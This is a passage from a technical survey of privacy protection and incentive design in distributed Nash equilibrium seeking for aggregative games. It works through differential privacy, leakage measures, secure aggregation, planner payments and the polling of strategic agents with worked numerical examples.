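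The noise cannot grow fast enough to prevent this without violating the conditions for convergence. Over an infinite run, the method can therefore protect only information that the equilibrium strategies do not reveal.

Wang and Nedić's definition of neighbouring games reflects this limit. The two cost functions must produce the same updates near the equilibrium, so the guarantee might cover what it would cost a firm to produce far more than usual. It does not cover the 10q and 20q in the Cournot example, which lead to different equilibria. If costs are quadratic and the equilibrium is away from any limits on the strategies, the guarantee covers nothing, because two quadratic functions with the same gradient near one point have the same gradient everywhere.

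Even for the games it covers, the proof of a finite total has a gap. It assumes that the averaging gradually erases the effect of a changed cost function on an agent's estimate. But the calculation above implies that when the observer sees the agent's own messages, this effect equals the change in the agent's strategy. The total is finite only if both cost functions lead to the same strategy quickly enough. How long this takes depends on the noise, but differential privacy requires a single ε that holds for every possible sequence of messages.

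Agents must also trust one another to some extent. Wang and Nedić warn that an agent with only one neighbour, like firms 1 and 3 in the Cournot example, may reveal extra information to that neighbour. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2024) explains that ordinary differential privacy implicitly assumes that agents cooperate to mask their data, and presents local differential privacy, in which each agent protects its own data, as the alternative. It also describes a version of weakened coupling for games without a common aggregate. *Differentially Private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Digraphs* (2025) covers networks whose communication links are one-way and change over time.

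### Random timing and random rounding

Meng and Ma (2026), in *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*, add no separate noise. They randomise when agents send messages and how they round them:

1. The agent calculates ρ, the difference between its last message and its current estimate.
2. It draws a random number ξ between a and 1, and sends a message only if ξ > σ·e^(−hρ²/γ_k).
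3. If it sends, it rounds its estimate to a multiple of D, choosing the multiple above or below at random so that the average is correct.

In the simulation, D was 15. An agent with an estimate of 52 would send 45 with probability 53% and 60 with probability 47%. In round 1,500, an agent whose estimate differed from its last message by 15 would send a new one with probability 11%. The decision to send is randomised because, under a predictable rule, an agent's silence would reveal that its estimate had barely changed.

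Because γ_k again weakens the exchanges, strategies converge to the exact equilibrium. Each round k is (0, δ_k)-differentially private with

δ_k = [ (σ/(1 − a))·√(2h/(e·γ_k)) + 1/D ] · K·τ_k²/γ_k

where e is Euler's number and K is a constant that depends on the game. Neighbouring games must behave alike near the equilibrium, as for Wang and Nedić.

A guarantee for one round can provide very little protection over a whole run, because the δ_k add up. If δ were 0.046 in every round, the sum would pass 1 after 22 rounds. Meng and Ma criticise earlier rounding methods because they guarantee only (0, 1) over infinitely many rounds. They prove that their own sum is finite if the sum of τ_k²/γ_k^1.5 is finite, and that it falls below 1 if D is large enough and h small enough.

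Their simulation does not meet this last condition. It used the same five electricity users, with consumption limited to ranges between 40 and 63. They report δ = 0.046 for round 1,500 alone. Calculating K from that figure gives a δ_k of about 0.7 in each of the first few rounds, so the sum exceeds 1 after two rounds. To keep the sum for the whole run below 1, D would have to exceed about 5,500. Agents would then report consumption of around 50 as either 0 or 5,500.

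The averaging attack also works here, because the rounding is correct on average. User 1 sent a message in 9.2% of the 1,500 rounds, or about 138 times. An attacker who averaged that many readings would be able to estimate User 1's settled strategy to within roughly 0.6, in an allowed range of 40 to 45.

With this method, each user sent messages in only 7% to 9% of rounds. The strategies also came closer to equilibrium than under Ye and colleagues' method, which stopped improving after about 200 rounds. The protection made an observer's estimate of user 1's gradient much less accurate, but this tests only one attack and does not replace a privacy guarantee for the whole run.

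### Measuring what an observer gains

Differential privacy ignores what an observer believed beforehand. *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games* instead uses pointwise maximal leakage, which starts from the probabilities of the possible cost functions. It measures how much a particular sequence of messages can improve an observer's best guess, in the worst case over everything the observer might want to guess. This equals

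log of the largest value of P(messages | cost functions) / P(messages)

over all cost functions that are possible beforehand.

In the earlier example of firm 1's noisy message, now with ε = 0.5, if its two possible cost functions are equally likely beforehand, the message can raise the probability of one of them from 50% to at most 62%. The ratio is 1.245 and the leakage is 0.22. The leakage can be larger for a cost function that was less likely beforehand. If 20q + ½q² had a probability of only 10%, the message could raise it to 15.5%, a leakage of 0.44.

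Leakage bounds add up over rounds, as ε does, but calculating the leakage of a whole run at once often gives a tighter bound. For the cost functions of all N agents together, the leakage bound never exceeds the corresponding differential privacy bound, so a designer with a fixed privacy budget can use less noise. Redesigning the methods of Ye and colleagues and of Wang and Nedić in this way gave smaller errors under the same budget. This advantage depends on knowing the probabilities, because without them the worst-case leakage bound equals the differential privacy bound.

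Leakage about one agent can exceed the differential privacy bound when its data resemble the others'. Suppose 50 firms buy the same fuel, so their costs are either all 10q + ½q² or all 20q + ½q². If the messages have an ε of 0.1 for each firm, an observer can combine the evidence from all 50 and reach odds of up to e^5, or 148 to 1. Differential privacy does not rule this out, because it compares games in which only one firm's cost changes. In the paper's simulations with correlated data, measured leakage about one player exceeded the bound with more than about ten players.

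### An attack by gradient matching

The same paper tests an attack on a vaccination game. Each player chooses the probabilities of taking various vaccines, and its cost depends on private health risks and on how many others are vaccinated. The attacker knows the learning rule and sees the noisy messages. It starts with random guesses for the private risks and repeats three steps:

1. It simulates each player's next update under its current guesses.
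2. It compares the predicted message with the real one.
3. It adjusts its guesses by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference.

The attacker's score is 1 plus the cosine similarity between its guesses and the true risks. A score of 1 means the guesses contain no useful information, and 2 means they are correct up to a common scale factor.

| Noise scale in round k | Result |
|---|---|
| No noise | The score rises over the rounds and comes close to 2 |
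| 1 + 0.5k, 1 + k or 1 + 1.5k | The more noise, the lower the score |

The protective noise was very large compared with the vaccination probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. By round 100, even the lowest of the three noise levels had a scale of 51. The attack results alone do not show whether players could still find an equilibrium with so much noise. A low score shows only that this attacker did badly, and the score does not measure errors in the overall scale of the risks.

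### Encryption and secure aggregation

Agents can keep the aggregate free of noise by hiding their individual inputs and revealing only the sum. Suppose the three Cournot firms produce 12, 18 and 30, and each pair secretly agrees on a random number. One firm adds the number to its output and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Firm | Output | Shared with firm 1 | Shared with firm 2 | Shared with firm 3 | Sends |
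|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | – | +25 | −40 | −3 |
| 2 | 18 | −25 | – | +7 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | +40 | −7 | – | 63 |

The messages sum to 60, the true total, but do not reveal any firm's output. Homomorphic encryption has a similar effect. A server adds encrypted numbers without reading them, and whoever holds the key decrypts the total.

Both methods leave the equilibrium unchanged, since every agent receives the exact sum. They need key exchange and extra computation, which Wang and Nedić give as a reason to prefer noise. They also work poorly when agents drop out. If firm 3 dropped out after agreeing on the random numbers, the other two messages would sum to −3 instead of 30, and the firms would need a way to recover the missing numbers.

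Encryption does not limit what the sum reveals, so each firm can still infer as much about its rivals as if it sensed total output directly. Meng and Ma note that earlier equilibrium-seeking methods based on secure computation provide no quantitative measure of how well they protect private data.

Agents can add less noise if they also use secure aggregation, which reveals only the total of their messages. If 100 agents each add enough noise to protect their own visible messages, the noise in the total is typically ten times as large as in one message. If only the total is visible, each agent could add a tenth as much noise, as long as the others also add their shares and don't reveal them.

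A trusted centre could also collect the data. In *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, Cummings, Kearns and colleagues study large games with a mediator that collects players' reports about themselves and suggests actions that players can ignore. In such a game, truthful reporting is approximately an equilibrium. Privacy can support honest reporting because a player has little to gain from lying if one report barely changes what the mediator suggests to others.

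### Protecting an agent whose neighbours sense its strategy

These methods for protecting messages don't help agent 2 in the three-agent example, because agent 1 senses agent 2's strategy directly. Agent 2 can hide its private parameter θ_2 only by playing differently. If it added fresh noise to its strategy every round, the privacy losses would accumulate.

Agent 2 can instead draw one random number w and follow gradient play as if its real parameter were θ_2 + w. Everything it does afterwards depends on θ_2 only through this sum, so even an infinite run reveals no more than the sum. With Laplace noise of scale 0.2, the total ε for distinguishing θ_2 = 1 from θ_2 = 1.1 is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Ye and colleagues mention a related method from distributed optimisation, in which agents perturb their cost functions instead of their messages.

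The agents converge to the exact equilibrium of a slightly different game. Agent 2's expected cost at equilibrium rises by about 0.04 from −1.47. Hiding a difference of 1 instead of 0.1 at the same ε would take ten times as much noise and raise the expected cost by about 3.9, far more than agent 2 gains from playing the game.

| Method | Protected data | Assumed observer | Effect on the equilibrium | Extra cost |
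|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading noise and steps (Ye and colleagues) | One agent's cost function | Sees all messages and knows all other cost functions | Agents stop near it, with an error bound that grows as 1/ε | Noise and steps must follow a fixed schedule |
| Weakened coupling (Wang and Nedić) | Features of a cost function that do not affect play near the equilibrium | Sees all messages | Exact convergence | Slower convergence |
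| Random timing and rounding (Meng and Ma) | The same features, with a weak guarantee over a whole run | Sees all messages and when agents stay silent | Exact convergence | Very coarse messages for a useful whole-run guarantee, though fewer of them |
| Encryption or secure aggregation | Individual inputs, but not their sum | Sees protected messages and the sum, without enough colluding agents | None | Keys, computation and recovery from dropouts |
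| One-time change to the cost function | One agent's private parameter | Sees every strategy forever | Agents reach the equilibrium of a slightly different game | A permanently worse strategy for the protected agent, on average |

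## What information would lead to a better outcome than Nash equilibrium?

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by moving alone, but the agents may all be able to lower their costs by moving together. In the three-agent example, every agent is better off at (3, 4, 3), the profile with the lowest total cost, than at the equilibrium.

| | Nash equilibrium | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
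| Strategies | 10/7, 12/7, 10/7 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Cost of agents 1 and 3, each | −1.02 | −1.5 |
| Cost of agent 2 | −1.47 | −2 |
| Total cost | −3.51 | −5 |

Agents that follow their own gradients will not stay at the joint optimum. Agent 2 could lower its cost to −3.125 by reducing its strategy from 4 to 2.5, which would raise the costs of agents 1 and 3 to about −0.38 each.

### How an agent affects others

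An agent's local aggregate tells it how its neighbours affect it. To lower the total cost, it must also know how it affects them. Let C(s) be the sum of all costs, with single-number strategies. When agent i raises its strategy by one small unit, the aggregate of each agent j rises by G_ji units, so

∇_i C = ∇_i J_i + Σ_j G_ji · (slope of J_j in z_j)

The sum on the right is agent i's externality, the effect of its strategy on the other agents' costs. In the example, the slope of J_j in z_j is −0.25·s_j. If agent 1 raises its strategy slightly from the Nash equilibrium, agent 2's cost falls by about 0.43 per unit, while agent 1's own cost hardly changes.

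The externality depends on other agents' private cost functions and on the weights G_ji, which run in the opposite direction to the weights G_ij used in z_i.

### When counting the aggregate twice is enough

In the example, links have the same weight in both directions and all agents react equally strongly. Agent i's externality is therefore −0.25·z_i, which it can compute from what it senses. The gradient of the total cost is

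s_i − 1 − 0.5·z_i

so agents that count their aggregate twice reach (3, 4, 3). With τ = 0.5, they need 30 rounds to cut their distance from it to a hundredth, compared with 12 for the Nash equilibrium. For the linear quadratic costs introduced at the start, this works whenever K_i G_ij = K_j G_ji for every pair, which is also the condition for a potential.

This shortcut can fail even on a symmetric network. At a coupling of 0.4, gradient play still reaches a Nash equilibrium, but the total cost has no minimum, and agents that counted their aggregate twice would raise their strategies without limit.

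The shortcut of counting the aggregate twice also leaves out harm that doesn't affect an agent's own choice. Suppose the coupling is 0.25 again, but each agent's cost includes an extra 0.5·z_i for its neighbours' noise. The Nash equilibrium stays the same, but the joint optimum moves to (1, 1, 1). The shortcut would raise the total cost from −0.37 at the Nash equilibrium to 2.

On a directed network, an agent may sense nothing useful. Suppose there is no noise, and agent 2 influences agents 1 and 3 but neither influences agent 2.

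| | Strategies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.25, 1, 1.25 | −2.06 |
| Everyone counts its aggregate twice | 1.5, 1, 1.5 | −2.00 |
| Joint optimum | 1.43, 1.71, 1.43 | −2.29 |

Agent 2's aggregate is always zero, so it needs data from agents 1 and 3 to find out that it should play 1.71. It would also need a reason to do so, because its own cost would rise from −0.5 to −0.24.

### Agents that share their sensitivities

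Agents that are willing to cooperate can send one another the missing information. Li, Xie and Hong (2020), in *Distributed Aggregative Optimization over Multi-Agent Networks*, study costs that depend on a common average. Each agent estimates this average from messages, much as in Koshal and colleagues' method. It also estimates how sensitive all agents' costs are to the average, and adds the resulting externality to its gradient.

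In their two-agent example, the costs are (s_1 − 1)² + σ² and (s_2 − 2)² + σ², where σ is the average strategy. The Nash equilibrium is (0.5, 1.5), with a total cost of 2.5, and the joint optimum is (0.25, 1.25), with a total cost of 2.25. The method converges linearly to the joint optimum if the total cost is strongly convex and smooth, the weights are doubly stochastic and the fixed step size is small enough.

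In a network game, each agent would have to tell the agents that influence it how sensitive it is to their actions, so messages would travel against the direction of influence.

### Prices that supply the missing term

A planner can make selfish agents account for their externalities by adding a payment p_i·s_i to each agent's cost. A positive p_i is a tax, and a negative p_i is a subsidy. If p_i equals agent i's externality at the joint optimum, the agent's own gradient at that optimum matches the gradient of the total cost.

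In the three-agent example, the right subsidies are 1, 1.5 and 1 per unit. Agent 1 then wants to play 1 + 1 + 0.25·4 = 3. The subsidies cost the planner 12, while the total cost falls by only 1.49. But the planner could recover the money through fixed fees of 3, 6 and 3, which wouldn't change the agents' choices. Every agent would still be better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, let the planner find the payments while the agents learn:

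p_i ← (1 − β)·p_i + β·(∇_i C − ∇_i J_i)

Here C can be any cost the planner wants to minimise. The planner must know the gradients of C and of each agent's cost at the current strategies, but not the agents' full cost functions or how they learn. Sometimes it needs less. To set a road toll, for example, it needs only traffic counts and the road's travel-time function, because the externality is the number of cars on the road times the delay that an extra car causes each of them.

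The payments can stop changing only at the optimum, provided that each set of payments leads to a single equilibrium and C is strictly convex. Methods that adjust prices by estimating how the equilibrium would respond can get stuck elsewhere. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two roads, where the travel time on each equals the share of drivers using it. With tolls of 2 and 0, everyone takes the free road and the average travel time is 1 instead of ½. A slight change in either toll would not make anyone switch, so a planner following the gradient would not change the tolls. The externality rule lowers the toll on the empty road and raises the other until both are ½.

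Convergence requires the payments to change ever more slowly relative to the agents' strategies. For linear quadratic network games, the paper's global convergence theorem also requires symmetric interactions.

In *Dynamic interventions with limited knowledge in network games*, Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh (2022) use the same kind of cost as the three-agent example and design payments for four levels of knowledge.

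| What the planner knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| The whole game | Computes the right payments once and keeps them fixed |
| The network and the coupling | Subsidises agent i by 0.25·Σ_j G_ji s_j per unit, in the example's numbers, and updates this as strategies change |
| The optimal strategies | Keeps raising the subsidy of agents below their target and lowering it for those above |
| What each agent would do alone | Learns the rest from agents' responses, if the network is symmetric and strategies and payments are unlimited |

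Each method leads to the joint optimum under its conditions, but all except the first require the planner to observe every agent's strategy. The planner could also steer agents by distorting what they sense, but payments don't require deception.

A planner with a limited budget must decide whose incentives to change. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) shows that with a large budget, the best changes follow a pattern given by one eigenvector of the network matrix. On the three-agent line, the pattern for complements is 1, 1.41, 1, so the planner encourages everyone and agent 2 most. For substitutes it is 1, −1.41, 1 or −1, 1.41, −1, so the planner moves agent 2 one way and the other two the opposite way. For large networks, *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) studies how to plan interventions from a graphon estimated from one observed network.

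### The social-gradient method

*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* proposes a rule that does not use the agents' own gradients:

p_i ← p_i + β·∇_i C(s)

The planner keeps the old payments if the new ones would fall outside a known safe set. It observes the agents' strategies as they learn, but does not need to know their cost functions or their learning rule.

The rule works because strong monotonicity limits how the equilibrium can respond to taxes. In a linear quadratic game with unlimited strategies, the stacked gradient is Ms − b for some matrix M and vector b, so the equilibrium under payments p is M⁻¹(b − p). If the planner raises p in the direction of ∇C, the equilibrium moves in the direction −M⁻¹∇C, and C changes at the rate

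−∇C · M⁻¹∇C

Strong monotonicity makes this negative unless ∇C is zero, even on a directed network.

The convergence theorem for the general method requires:

- a strongly monotone and smooth stacked gradient;
- a strongly convex C with a Lipschitz gradient, whose minimum is not at the limits of the allowed strategies;
- agents that converge to the equilibrium at a guaranteed rate whenever payments stay fixed;
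- payments that change ever more slowly than strategies, with diminishing step sizes for both.

In one test, five players on a directed network had strategies between −2 and 2. The planner set C to half the squared distance between their strategies and its target strategies. From 100 random starting points, the payments approached the correct values, whether players moved part of the way towards the current equilibrium or towards their best responses in each round. A separate two-player test showed that a planner who adjusts payments too quickly reacts to strategies that are still far from equilibrium, while one who adjusts them too slowly takes longer to finish.

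With this choice of C, the rule raises an agent's tax when the agent is above its target and lowers it when the agent is below. Shakarami and colleagues do the same when the planner knows the optimal strategies. The new paper extends the idea to other objectives and learning rules. But if C is the agents' total cost, the planner cannot compute the gradient of C without information about their costs and the network. The method therefore suits a planner with its own objective, such as keeping electricity use near a target. The safe set also depends on the agents' private costs, so the planner needs at least a cautious estimate of that set.

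### Polling agents who may lie

Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, published in October 2026, consider a planner who doesn't know the network or the agents' private costs. It must set one public price for each activity, such as a funding rate for each research field. With a single activity, agent i's payoff is

p·s_i − w_i·(½s_i² − δ·s_i·z_i)

where w_i is private. If p and w_i are 1 and δ is 0.25, this is the three-agent example with the sign reversed. The average payoff at equilibrium is ½φp², where φ depends on all the private costs and the network. In the example, φ is about 2.34. The planner maximises this average minus a penalty ½μ(p − p_0)² for moving away from the initial price p_0, which gives

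p = p_0/(1 − φ/μ)

The planner estimates φ by polling:

1. It picks an agent at random and starts two random walks from it. Each walk continues to a random neighbour with probability δ and otherwise stops.
2. It collects the number of neighbours of the agents along each walk, which corrects for all the paths not taken.
3. The polled agent and the agents at the ends of the walks report how their private costs affect their response to the price.
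4. The planner combines the answers into an estimate φ̂ and moves the price a small step towards p_0 + (φ̂/μ)·p.

It needs two walks because φ contains squared centralities, and squaring a single noisy estimate would overestimate them on average. Multiplying two independent estimates avoids this bias.

With truthful reports, the expected squared error in the price falls roughly as 1/t after t polls. The bound on this error depends on how much agents differ in their costs and centralities, and only indirectly on the number of agents, although it grows with that number on a star network. It assumes weak network effects, a large enough penalty, and private costs unrelated to an agent's position in the network.

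Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a network of 317,080 authors linked by co-authorship, with ten research fields. After about 12,000 exchanges between pairs of agents, the planner had achieved all but about 0.001% of the possible welfare gain. The best competing method needed 316 times as many exchanges. To reduce the shortfall by another factor of a hundred, the planner needed a tenth as many exchanges as that competitor. However, the chosen parameters made network effects weak. An isolated author has a centrality of 1, and no author's could exceed 1.25. The parameters also kept the best prices within about 4% of the initial ones.

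An agent that wants a higher price may misreport w_i, but it may not know whether to overstate or understate it. A higher w_i lowers φ by making effort more costly, but in this model it also raises φ by making the agent benefit more from its neighbours' effort. The planner adds to this uncertainty by showing the polled agent several summaries of the walks, only one of which is genuine. Overstating w_i would backfire under some summaries and understating it under others, so an agent that judges each report by its worst case does best by reporting almost truthfully.

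In simulations with 1,000 such agents, all told the truth when the planner used well-designed decoys, and none told the truth without them. The table gives the average price error for the least varied costs tested.

| Network effect δ | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 8.6% | 8.9% |

In the last row, honesty no longer made the price more accurate, because stronger network effects make the estimates noisier. Decoys still reduced the error from 52% to 12% at δ = 0.05 when costs varied most.

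On the co-authorship network, the decoys kept everyone truthful only if agents put at least 80% of the weight on the worst case and the rest on the best case. For more optimistic agents, the planner would need something else, such as payments for honest reports. The theory also relies on linear-quadratic payoffs.

A public price is the same for every agent, even if some agents' strategies affect others more. In the three-agent example, a uniform subsidy of about 1.15 per unit lowers the total cost before payments to −4.92, achieving 95% of the possible improvement. When only agent 2 influences the others, the best uniform subsidy achieves 30%.

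### The case for leaving agents at equilibrium

When agents affect one another only weakly, there is little to gain. *Asymmetric Network Games* uses the network's eigenvalues to bound the welfare lost at a particular approximate equilibrium. A similar calculation applies to the example's cost function on any symmetric network with unlimited strategies. If x is the coupling times the spectral norm, moving from the Nash equilibrium to the joint optimum can improve the total by at most a fraction

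x²/(1 − 2x)

At x = 0.1 this is 1.3%, which may not justify collecting every agent's strategy and trusting a planner with the data.

The planner's objective may also leave out some of the people affected. The three identical Cournot firms each produce 18 at the Nash equilibrium and earn 486. Taxes that maximised their total profit before tax would cut each firm's output to 12.9 and raise its pre-tax profit to 579, but buyers' gains from trade would fall from 1,458 to 744. The output that maximises the combined gains of buyers and firms is 22.5 per firm, which is also the Wardrop equilibrium. Shakarami and colleagues test their taxes on ten Cournot firms and call the firms' maximum total profit the social optimum, although it excludes buyers' gains.

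Badly designed payments can do harm. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) finds that, when each driver adds noticeably to congestion, charging drivers for the delay they cause others gives a worse guarantee than no toll, judged by the worst equilibrium in the worst game. Such tolls make the best outcome an equilibrium but can leave worse equilibria in place. The worst case may be unusual, however. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) finds that the bound on inefficiency falls as drivers prefer their equilibrium routes by a wider margin, with or without tolls.

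### The case for intervening

Strong interactions can make the Nash equilibrium much worse than the joint optimum. In the three-agent example, x ≈ 0.35 and the joint optimum improves the total by 42%, close to the formula's limit of 43%. At x = 0.45 the limit is 203%, and it grows without bound as x approaches ½. Better learning by the agents would not recover this loss, because they have already reached the equilibrium they were looking for.

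When a game has several equilibria, agents may also settle at a poor one. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) tests a decentralised learning method that agents use to search for the best equilibrium. The test ran for 250 million rounds on a game with seven agents and three actions each. The game has three equilibria with different levels of welfare, and the profile with the highest welfare is not one of them.

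A planner doesn't always need data on the whole system. In congestion games, *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* finds that the best tolls based only on local information give guarantees comparable to those of existing tolls that use global information.
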